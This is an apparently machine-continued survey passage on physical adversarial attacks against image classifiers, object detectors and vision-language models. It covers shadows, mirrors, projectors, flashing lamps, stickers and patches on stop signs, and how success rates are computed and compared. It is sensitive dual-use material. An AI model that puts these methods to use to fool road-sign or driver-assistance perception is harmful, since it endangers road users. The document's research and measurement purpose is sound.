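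The researchers chose each shadow to work across simulated changes in brightness, blur and viewing angle. For the outdoor test, they used cardboard to cast a shadow on a US "speed limit 25" sign and moved a camera towards it. The classifier misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, and in 95.91% of them labelled it "speed limit 35". In a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun, the error rate was between 95% and 100% for four signs.

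These results show that a shadow can fool a sign classifier through a real camera, but the outdoor rate comes from one video of one sign. The researchers also cropped each outdoor frame to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier, whereas a car has to find the sign first. They report no error rate for shadows in random places, so the tests don't show how often a tree's shadow might cause the same mistake.

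The sun's movement limits how long such an attack lasts. In a simulation with eight German speed limit signs, Zhong and colleagues fixed the cardboard so that its shadow would cause an error at 8:30 a.m. The error lasted from less than a minute to several minutes, depending on the sign. An attacker could use the sun's movement to choose when the error occurs, but has little control over which wrong label appears. The method also needs one strong light source, because weak light or several lamps leave only a faint shadow.

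In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) use a mirror to reflect sunlight onto an object through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out, which give the light a colour and a shape. A particle swarm search chooses the position, size, shape, colour and opacity. The researchers report success rates above 99% on image files and say the attack also worked on real objects with sunlight or a flashlight.

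The version for image files is easier in two ways. The search could place the coloured shape anywhere in the picture, including on sky or distant background that a mirror couldn't light. It also painted the shape over the photograph, which mixes the old pixel value x with the new colour c:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha c$$

With an opacity α of 0.5, painting black over a pixel with a value of 240 lowers the value to 120. A real reflection adds light, so it can't darken the spot it falls on, except indirectly if the camera shortens its exposure. For the physical tests, Wang and colleagues limited the search to seven colours measured in actual reflections, because the reflected light often differed in colour from the plastic.

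### Projectors and lasers

A projector can put a detailed pattern on an object from a distance. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used one to hide stop signs from detectors. They first shone a series of plain colours on the sign, recorded the resulting colours with a camera, and trained a small network to predict how any other projection would appear on camera. They then optimised the pattern through this network, so the search used colours that the projector could produce on that surface. The range of colours is narrower than with a printed sticker, because a stop sign's red paint reflects little green or blue light and most projections on it look reddish.

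In dim surroundings, the best patterns hid the sign in more than 99% of camera frames. The researchers tested two sign classifiers and two detectors, including YOLOv3, which the Auburn study also used. Patterns designed to fool the detectors also fooled Google's commercial image recognition service in up to 100% of cases. Both percentages come from the most favourable conditions, so they aren't typical success rates.

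*Adversarial Laser Beam*, a 2021 paper by Ranjie Duan's group, describes a simpler optical attack. Zhong and colleagues explain that the beam passes in front of the object and is itself the disturbance, so the attacker doesn't need to construct a detailed pattern. Wang and colleagues list it among the attacks that work in the dark but do badly in strong light.

### Coloured light and vision-language models

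*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, from April 2026, uses triangular patches of light that combine elements of these methods. Nine numbers describe each triangle's position, size, shape and colour. A genetic algorithm tries many triangles, combines the numbers of the most damaging ones and makes random changes. The researchers used the same 300 photographs as the 2025 relighting study, so the results for image files are directly comparable. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP.

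| Model | Original | Shadow | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 84% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 82% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 95% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 79% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

The shadow attack lowered these models' accuracy by only 3 to 16 percentage points, whereas it had fooled the sign classifiers on more than 90% of photographs. The coloured triangles lowered accuracy far more, even though each could cover at most about 5% of a square picture. Part of the difference may come from the simulation, which used half-opaque colours of any darkness and so could produce effects that real light can't.

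The altered pictures also caused errors in models that answer questions in words. LLaVA-1.6's share of correct answers, as marked by GPT-4, fell from 64% to 26%, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 45% to 3%. The study included only models from before 2025.

For the physical test, the researchers filmed household objects with a phone on a tripod and projected the triangles with a flashlight, coloured plastic and a cut-out. The real light fooled models in some frames, but a model's result on image files was a poor guide to its result in this test. OpenAI's CLIP had lost the most accuracy on image files but was among the models fooled less often, while EVA-CLIP had lost the least and was among those fooled more often.

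For captioning and question answering, the researchers give selected examples from the videos instead of success rates. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase. These examples show that such errors happen under real light, but not how often. The researchers also call their method the first physical attack on vision-language models, although Ruan and colleagues had already filmed real objects in misleading poses in their 2024 AdvDreamer work.

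### Light timed to disturb the camera

Many cameras record a picture one row at a time, a design called a rolling shutter. If a lamp flickers, some rows receive more light than others and the picture has stripes, but people see steady light if the flicker is fast enough. Athena Sayles and colleagues used this effect in *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), lighting an object so that the camera would record a misleading pattern of stripes that a person at the scene couldn't see.

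Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, studied a different weakness. To show both bright and dark areas clearly, many cameras take several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merge them. This is one form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, and it assumes that the light stays the same throughout. A flashing lamp breaks that assumption. The extra light in exposure b is

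$$Q_b = E \int_{\text{exposure } b} p(t)\,dt$$

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera and p(t) runs from 0, when the lamp is off, to 1, when it is fully on. If Q differs enough between exposures, the camera merges pictures that don't match.

The researchers tested seven cameras in a dim room, comparing regular flashes with steady light and with irregular flashing. Some cameras produced brighter pictures, one lost contrast in parts of the picture, and two repeatedly went dark. In 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera, the picture was at least 80% darker than under steady light.

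These percentages are relative to a brightly lit picture, so they exaggerate how much the flashes darkened the original scene. The Wyze camera's typical brightness value was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the regular flashes. A frame identical to the original dim scene would therefore count as more than 80% darker than the one under steady light. Surprisingly, the regular flashes still made the picture slightly darker than it was with no lamp. The timing of the flashes clearly mattered, since the Wyze camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with regular flashes and in none of the twenty with the other lights.

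Faulty merging can't explain everything, though. Compared with steady light, one camera that wasn't using HDR lost at least half its brightness in 27.0% of frames. Domeke and colleagues take this as a sign that strong flashing can also disturb other parts of a camera's processing.

The study measured damage to images, so it doesn't show that any model gave a wrong label. The closest it came was a test with a parked car and a comma 3X, a camera device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, while a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's screen stopped showing a path, but the researchers couldn't see what its internal models had recognised.

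### Daylight, distance and bystanders

The effect of added light depends on how bright it is relative to the existing light. Lovisotto and colleagues calculate that a typical office projector can deliver about 2,000 lux (a measure of light per unit area) to one square metre. Office lighting provides about 500 lux, so the projector makes the lit parts of a pattern five times as bright as the unlit parts. On a sunny day with about 18,000 lux, the same projector makes them only 11% brighter. The largest projectors are ten or more times as powerful, but they are expensive and hard to hide.

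The flashing attack is even more sensitive to ambient light. With the iPhone, the lamp raised the typical brightness value by 60.4 in darkness, but the value fell slightly, by 6.1 at 27 lux, which is dim for a room, and by 4.5 at 239 lux. In a simulated daytime scene, the effect stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings.

If a lamp spreads its light evenly over a cone, doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the light on any given area. The brightness increase in the iPhone's picture fell less steeply, from 60.6 at 2 metres to 28.9 at 4 metres and 12.6 at 8 metres. The camera's processing may explain the difference, since it doesn't convert light to pixel values in strict proportion. Turning the lamp 30° away from the camera at 2 metres cut the increase to 14.7. The researchers tested only stationary cameras, and keeping a lamp pointed at the camera of an approaching car would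 be harder.

Shadow and reflection attacks use sunlight, so they don't have to overpower it, but they work only while the sun is out and in the right place. They also require equipment near the object. Zhong and colleagues argue that people overlook shadows because they are so common, but they didn't test this with observers, who might notice the cardboard even if they ignored its shadow. A projected pattern leaves no trace afterwards, but it is easier to see while it is on.

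## Why do attacks that work on image files often fail on real objects?

An attack computed on an image file depends on exact pixel values, and printing and photographing the result changes nearly all of them. This degrades faint, fine patterns most. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could survive well enough to matter on a road. The patterns that did survive were mostly coarse and easy to see, and their designers had optimised them over many views instead of one. Attacks still usually succeed less often on photographs of real objects than on image files, a difference called the digital-physical gap.

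### From the file to the model

An attacker might alter a photo of a stop sign by making some pixels 16 brightness steps lighter and others 16 steps darker. In the image file, this pattern can also cover the trees and sky around the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that an attacker on the street can't control the background, which changes with the camera's position. Any part of the pattern that lay outside the sign is therefore lost.

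A printer can produce only a limited range of colours and doesn't reproduce even those exactly, so two slightly different colours in the file may look the same on paper. A glossy surface reflects the sky, which adds light to dark and pale areas alike and weakens the contrast between them. Folds in cloth hide parts of the pattern.

Distance removes detail. A stop sign is about 76 cm tall, so if it fills 32 pixels of the picture, each pixel records the average colour of an area about 2.4 cm across. At twice the distance, that area is 4.8 cm across. Suppose the pattern changes four neighbouring pixels, and the camera then moves back until each pair merges into one:

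$$+16,\,-16,\,+16,\,-16 \;\to\; 0,\,0 \qquad\qquad +16,\,+16,\,-16,\,-16 \;\to\; +16,\,-16$$

The fine pattern on the left disappears, but the coarser one on the right survives. Doubling the distance again would remove the coarser pattern too. Viewing the sign from an angle has a similar effect, but only in one direction. At 60° from straight on, the sign looks half as wide, so columns of the pattern merge but rows don't.

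Dim light weakens the pattern along with the rest of the sign until the camera lengthens its exposure. Poor focus and movement spread each point of light over its neighbours, and the sensor adds random noise that may be stronger than the pattern. The camera's software then smooths small differences between neighbouring pixels, whether they come from noise or from an attack. JPEG compression stores fine variation less precisely or drops it. Finally, the picture has to fit the model's input, and shrinking it from 3,000 pixels wide to 300 leaves one pixel for every hundred.

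### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio first measured these losses in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception-v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Software used markers in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures at their original size. The camera faced the page almost directly, in ordinary indoor light, so this was a mild test of distance and angle.

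Their "fast" method changes every pixel value by the full budget ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss L:

$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(X, y)\big)$$

The "least-likely-class" method targets the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It takes up to 20 steps of one brightness level each and recalculates the direction at every step, which produces a subtler pattern.

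To compare the two, the researchers defined the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working after printing and photographing (T):

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv})\big)\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv})\big)}{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv})\big)}$$

C is 1 if the model labels a picture correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If an attack fools the model on 50 pictures that the model originally labelled correctly, and the model labels 10 of them correctly again in the photographs, d is 10/50, or 20%.

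| Attack and largest pixel change | Accuracy, altered files | Accuracy, photos of altered prints | Accuracy, photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

The least-likely-class method did the most damage on image files but the least on photographed prints. With a budget of 16, it left the model with almost no correct answers on files, but accuracy on photographed prints was only about 11 points lower than for clean prints. With a budget of 4, it made almost no difference in photographs. The cruder fast method, with a budget of 16, lost none of its effect when the images were printed and photographed.

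These rates come from small samples. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures, and the destruction rate covers only those that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. For the fast method with a budget of 16, that was about 50 pictures, so 12.5% is about six. The formula also makes attacks look slightly more durable than they are, because it requires the model to have recognised the clean file but not a photograph of the clean print. Photographing the clean prints lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in the tests with a budget of 16, so the camera caused some of the errors that count as surviving attacks.

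Kurakin and colleagues also let the attacker choose pictures on which the attack had already worked with a confidence of at least 0.8. This lowered the fast method's destruction rate to 5.1% but raised the least-likely-class method's rate to 87.5%. The researchers suggest that a search reaches this level of confidence by making delicate adjustments, which a camera easily destroys.

In a further test, they used software to apply one change at a time to 1,000 pictures. Altering the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, including as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks made in many small steps. This fits the view that attacks fail mainly because fine detail is lost.

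### The first stop-sign tests

A car's camera views a sign from a changing distance and angle, while the phone in the 2016 experiment stayed in much the same position. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this difference would make the attack fail. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO, allowing much larger pixel changes than usual. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

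From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect. The destruction rate, apparently the share of signs detected when clean that were still detected when altered, rose from 32% (21 of 65) to 86% (24 of 28).

In one test, however, patterns worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues also used YOLO to test patterns designed against a road-sign classifier, and those made with the fast method had a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 metres but 22% at 1.5 metres. They explain that patterns made against this classifier were coarser. The sample was tiny, since YOLO found only about nine of the 30 clean signs at 1.5 metres, but the explanation agrees with the averaging example above. The range of distances over which a pattern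 works best isn't always the nearest.

For a road test, the group fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely got an altered sign wrong. It once labelled one a sports ball for two frames, which the researchers attributed to ordinary detector error. They concluded that a car could still stop by taking a majority vote over its video frames.

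The experiment showed that patterns computed for a single view fail when the view changes, but it couldn't show that every pattern would. The attack also had a poorly chosen objective, as the researchers acknowledge. It was designed to lower every number in YOLO's output, including the box coordinates, instead of only the score for "stop sign". They ended by asking whether anyone could make an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

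### Optimising over many views

An answer came the same month from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for a pattern that works on average over many views:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, \big\|\text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

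Here x is the object's original surface, x′ is the altered one and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is one way of viewing the object, drawn at random from a chosen range T, and 𝔼 is the average over these draws. The second term limits visible change by measuring colour differences in LAB, a colour system in which equal distances look about equally different to people. λ sets how much those differences count.

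Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so each step of the search uses a sample. For 3D objects, the program renders 40 views, works out how the surface should change for each one, and changes it in the average direction. Suppose a fine pattern raises the log-probability of "rifle" by 4 at one distance and by 0 at nine others, for an average of 0.4. A coarse pattern that raises it by 1 at all ten distances averages 1, so the search keeps the coarse pattern even though the fine one is four times as strong at its best distance.

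Athalye and colleagues used a renderer to simulate different poses, distances, backgrounds and lighting. They also simulated printing errors by multiplying the red, green and blue values by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3, because colours varied from one 3D print to the next. They then printed a turtle designed so that Inception-v3 would classify it as a rifle, and a baseball designed so that it would be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from many sides.

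Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It gave the baseball the chosen label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the right one in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. In simulation, designs for ten objects with 20 target labels each had produced the chosen label in 83.4% of views on average. That average includes many designs that the group never printed, so comparing it with the results for the two printed objects doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real performance.

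The turtle is good evidence against the objection about angle, because each side showed the camera a different part of the pattern and the label still stayed wrong. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the farthest camera in the simulated 3D views was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. The stop-sign test had tripled the distance, and an approaching car covers a much wider range. The researchers note that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

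### Stickers on a stop sign

The sticker experiment by Eykholt and colleagues covered a wider range of distances. Like EOT, their method averages over many views, but some of those views are real photographs of the sign, because the researchers thought that purely simulated ones would miss subtle physical effects. Athalye's group objected that taking and preparing so many photographs is expensive and that the method doesn't extend easily to 3D objects. The search looks for the pattern δ that gives

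$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\; \lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, L\Big(f\big(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)\big),\, y^*\Big)$$

The last term is the average over views. $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, and $T_i$ tilts and resizes the pattern to match it. M is a mask that confines the pattern to the stickers. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the pattern cover the whole sign, then noted where the strongest changes were concentrated.

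NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues on printed spectacle frames:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \,\in\, R(\delta)} \;\prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'|$$

P is a list of colours the printer can produce, and R(δ) is the set of colours in the pattern. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies its distances from every colour in P. The product is zero if the colour matches any of them, and it grows as the colour moves away from them all. Adding this score to the search steers it towards colours that will print as intended.

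The group photographed a real stop sign in the laboratory from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to one side. When the sign had black and white stickers on it, a US road-sign classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs. With a second set of stickers, shaped like the words "love" and "hate", the classifier gave that label in 10. Four of the five failures were at 5 feet, the shortest distance, which is further evidence that moving closer doesn't always help an attacker.

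The researchers then filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. The first set of stickers produced the chosen label in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and a printed poster covering the whole sign did so in every frame. The classifier always recognised the unaltered sign. Another set of stickers succeeded against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, in 80% of laboratory positions and 87.5% of frames from the car.

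As in the later shadow experiment, people cropped each picture to the sign before giving it to the classifier. When the researchers used looser, random crops, the chosen label appeared about 70% of the time with the first classifier and 60% with the second. Both classifiers still mislabeled at least 90% of the pictures.

### Do the stickers fool a detector?

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiment (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Faster R-CNN first proposes boxes that may contain something and then labels each one. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers gave no detection rates because they considered the result too obvious to need statistics.

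Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a classifier is a poor stand-in for a detector. Cropping a picture tightly to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle, so the signs given to the classifier are always about the same size. The classifiers also used images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64, so an attacker has more pixels to change. Finally, a detector's box rarely fits the sign exactly, so the pattern has to work even if it appears slightly to the left in one frame and slightly too large in the next.

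They were also puzzled that a network's errors would stay consistent across so many distances and angles, and thought tight cropping was the most likely explanation. The turtle is evidence against this as a general explanation, because cropping an image can't undo an object's rotation in three dimensions. But the turtle fooled a classifier, so the question about detectors remained open.

Eykholt's group had designed its stickers against two particular classifiers and made no claim about detectors. The October experiment therefore tested whether the stickers would transfer to detectors. Their failure left open whether a pattern designed for a detector would work, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown such a pattern. Two months later, three of the four researchers reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, though the changes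 had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

Two more demonstrations followed in 2018. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their sticker method to YOLO v2, which divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each. A sign disappears only if none of these 1,805 boxes gives "stop sign" a high enough probability. The search therefore minimises the highest one:

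$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P\big(s, b, y, f(x)\big)$$

where s is a cell, b a box and y the label "stop sign". Each step pushes down whichever box is currently most confident. The researchers also placed the sign at random positions, sizes and angles in simulated scenes, so that the pattern would work whichever cells it fell in. This dealt directly with Lu's point about shifting boxes.

| Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Laboratory | Outdoors |
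|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster designed for YOLO v2, tested on Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results countered the October objection because the same kinds of detector now missed a real, altered sign in most frames, at distances of up to 30 feet. The attack was less effective outdoors, so its success still depended on conditions, especially when the pattern had to transfer to another detector. YOLO v2 still found the sign in more than a quarter of outdoor frames with the poster and more than a third with the stickers, so a vote over several frames might sometimes detect the sign. Eykholt and colleagues left tests from moving vehicles to later work, and neither detector was a commercial sign reader.

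### Why patches are meant to be seen

The 2018 method dropped the usual limit on the size of the pattern and put a smoothness term in its place. A common version, which Sharif's group also introduced to this field, is total variation:

$$\text{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

For each pixel, a is the difference in brightness from its neighbour to one side, and b is the difference from its neighbour below. In the averaging example, the fine row has three jumps of 32 brightness steps and the coarse row has one, so the fine row receives three times the penalty, even though both rows contain the same changes of 16. With this penalty, the attacker looks for changes broad enough to survive averaging and no longer requires them to be small.

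Making a pattern hard for people to see conflicts with making it work on a real object, because a camera has to register the pattern before it can affect the model. *Robust Physical-World Attacks* calls this a physical limit on how imperceptible a change can be. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* notes that road signs are so plain that almost anything added to them shows.

Adversarial patches don't need to be invisible. Tom Brown and colleagues used EOT to design a small picture that causes a chosen error in almost any scene where someone places it. The designer changes nothing outside the patch but can use any colours within it. Patches suit printing well because they can have strong contrasts and large shapes, and one design works on many objects.

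*ShapeShifter* argues that people would probably notice its patterns but wouldn't mistake the sign for anything else, so the signs still count as adversarial examples. Eykholt's group hoped that passers-by would take the stickers for graffiti and ignore them. But Gilmer and colleagues called the altered signs "far from subtle" and noted that the changes are small only if one measures how many pixels changed and ignores how much each one changed.

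### How much of the gap remains?

Resizing is still a problem for newer patches. Harrison Bagley's team designed patches that hide a person from YOLOv2 in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (November 2025). Their method groups each patch's pixels into single-colour clusters and redraws the clusters' borders throughout the search. Averaging neighbouring pixels of the same colour leaves them unchanged, so the patch loses less when the camera moves back or the software shrinks the picture.

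The team first pasted the patches into photographs and measured average precision, a score that accounts for both missed people and false detections. Clean photographs scored 100 because the team treated YOLOv2's own detections on them as the correct answers. A patch of random pixels lowered the score to 92.2. An influential patch design from 2019 lowered it to 25.0, and the two cluster-based patches lowered it to 22.2 and 16.3. Clustering a patch only after the search gave 30.6, so the benefit came from including the clusters in the search.

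For the physical tests, the team showed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, which kept the pose, position and lighting the same for every patch. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45° to either side. The new patches did better than the 2019 design at most distances and angles. All the patches generally weakened with distance, but some results jumped sharply from one distance to the next. The team suggests the camera and ambient light may be responsible. When real people wore or held the patches, both designs only partly hid them and failed in most cases where the person moved or turned.

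The ranking of the patches therefore carried over from files to a real camera, but the size of the gap is unknown because the two sets of tests used different measures. The file tests measured average precision, while the camera tests measured the detector's confidence that it saw an object. Showing the patches on a screen also avoids the losses from ink and paper, so printed patches might do worse.

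The remaining gap is clearest when patches are tried on detectors they weren't designed for. On files, the cluster-based patches designed for YOLOv2 also lowered the scores of Faster R-CNN to about 70 and DETR, a transformer, to about 50. When the team tried the patches on unfamiliar detectors through a camera, the results were "not good enough to be reported". An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use would therefore gain much less from these patches than the file results suggest.

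The choice of camera probably matters too, since each model processes its pictures differently. Bagley's team cites earlier work in which the choice of camera significantly affected an attack, but didn't compare cameras itself. The 2016 experiment with printed photographs used only one phone. The closest comparison is Domeke's test of flashing lamps, which affected different cameras in different ways. But those cameras were responding to changing light, and a printed pattern might survive equally well in all of them.

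### Poses need no printer

An adversarial pose avoids many of these losses. The attacker prints nothing, so ink and paper don't matter. Turning a bus on its side changes its whole outline, and the new outline largely survives blur, compression and resizing. This helps explain why the Auburn group could film an ordinary umbrella and street sign, without preparing them for the camera, and find frames that Inception-v3 mislabelled.

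However, a pose attack requires the object to be in that pose. A designer can make a sticker that works from many directions and leave the sign upright, but a pose changes whenever the object or the camera moves. Pose attacks also weaken when moved from image files to real objects. AdvDreamer's effect on OpenCLIP fell by about half when the researchers filmed real objects.

How long such an error lasts depends on which part of the pose causes it. As a car approaches an overturned bus, the distance and viewing angle change from frame to frame, but the bus stays upside down. An error may last only a few frames if the model fails within a narrow range of yaw, but it may last for the whole approach if the model fails on upside-down buses in general.

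## How is success measured, and why do reported rates disagree?

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, digitally placed a 10-inch square patch on thousands of photographed road signs. The detector Faster R-CNN then missed or mislabelled 50.5% of the signs. *REAP* reports an attack success rate of 39.2% for the same test, and could also have reported a 30-percentage-point rise in errors. All three numbers are correct, but they differ because the detector failed on 20.2% of the signs even without a patch.

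### What goes in the denominator

Let $c_i$ be 1 if the model is right about object i before the attack and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a_i$ be the same for the answer after the attack. For N objects, the three rates are

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-a_i), \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-a_i)}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad \text{rise} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)$$

Hingun and colleagues count only the signs that the detector found before the patch was added. The plain error rate also includes failures that the attacker didn't cause, so a blank sticker would count as a success on any sign too far away to detect.

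If a patch never helps the detector, the plain error rate is m + (1 − m)s, where m is the clean error rate and s is the success rate. Here that gives 0.202 + 0.798 × 0.392, or 51.5%. The reported 50.5% is slightly lower, perhaps because the detector found a few signs only after the patch was on them.

The middle formula requires matching pictures of each object before and after the attack, which are easy to produce with software but hard to get outdoors. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a printed pattern. They photographed the plain car and the wrapped one about a week apart, so they could compare only overall error rates.

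### Which errors count?

An attack's targeted success rate is never higher than its untargeted rate and can be much lower. For the *APRICOT* dataset (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. Each patch was meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. Patches designed for Faster R-CNN made it report the chosen object in 17% of photographs and an object of any kind in 43%.

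To count these false detections, one has to decide which boxes the patch caused. Braunegg and colleagues measured the overlap between a predicted box A and the patch's box B as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

They accepted an overlap of 0.10 or more because a patch often produces several small boxes. They ignored any box more than twice the size of the patch so that a correctly detected bench under the patch would not count as a success. Requiring an overlap of 0.50 lowered the rates only slightly. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added exact outlines and more accurate boxes for the patches.

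Success rates also depend on the confidence threshold, a cut-off set by the user above which a detector reports an object. Suppose a detector finds a plain stop sign with a confidence of 0.90 and the same sign with a sticker at 0.40. The attack fails if the cut-off is 0.30 but succeeds if it is 0.50. For a patch that creates a false object, a higher cut-off makes success harder. *APRICOT* used a cut-off of 0.30 and Di used 0.25, while Hingun's group used the value that best balanced missed signs against false alarms on separate photographs.

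Average precision combines results over many cut-offs, which avoids having to choose one. However, a working system normally runs at one cut-off, and average precision doesn't measure how many signs the system will miss there.

Missed objects and false reports can even move in opposite directions. With TP for correct detections, FP for false ones and FN for missed objects, the two usual measures are

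$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

Di and colleagues also give results for a scale model of a car. The camouflage lowered the precision of the detector YOLOv5 from 97.4% to 45.1%, because YOLOv5 reported many more false objects. But the miss rate also fell, from 31.6% to 19.8%. The camouflage therefore worked well as measured by precision, even though it made the car easier to detect.

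### Success in some views or in all of them

Most objects appear in several views, and there are at least three ways to combine the results. Let $e_{ik}$ be 1 if the model is wrong about object i in view k, out of n views:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_i\sum_k e_{ik}, \qquad \text{any view} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_k e_{ik}, \qquad \text{every view} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_k e_{ik}$$

If ten signs each fool the model from exactly one of 20 positions, the success rate is 5% averaged over all views, 100% if a sign has to work from any one view, and 0% if it has to work from every view. A search for the worst pose estimates the "any view" rate. An attacker who wants a car to misread a sign during its whole approach needs success in nearly every view, so the average may greatly overstate how well the attack works.

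Rates also depend on the test conditions. *The Fluorescent Veil*, a 2025 paper, describes fluorescent-ink stickers activated by ultraviolet light. The attack's 98.31% success rate against road-sign recognition is for low light, so it isn't comparable to an average that includes sunny days.

### How much can 20 photographs tell?

Suppose an attack works in 16 of 20 photographs. The observed rate is 80%, but a second set of 20 would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in n independent photographs, its ends are

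$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p$ = 0.8 and n = 20, the numerator is 0.896 ± 0.200 and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. An attack that worked in 16 of 20 photographs and one that worked in 13 of 20 could easily be equally good. With 160 successes in 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%.

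Small groups within a large study have the same problem. Braunegg and colleagues report that severely angled patches caused untargeted errors most often. When patches designed for Faster R-CNN were tested on it, the rate was 78% for severely angled patches and 42% for the other angles. But the 78% is seven of only nine photographs, and the interval runs from 45% to 94%.

The formula assumes that each photograph is a separate trial, which video frames are not. If a study has m frames of each object and the results for two frames of the same object have a correlation of ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

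$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The AdvDreamer films had 3,807 frames of 12 objects, or about 317 per object. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 24 independent frames. The true correlation is unknown, but an interval calculated from 3,807 separate trials would be far too narrow.

### From frames to a confirmed sign

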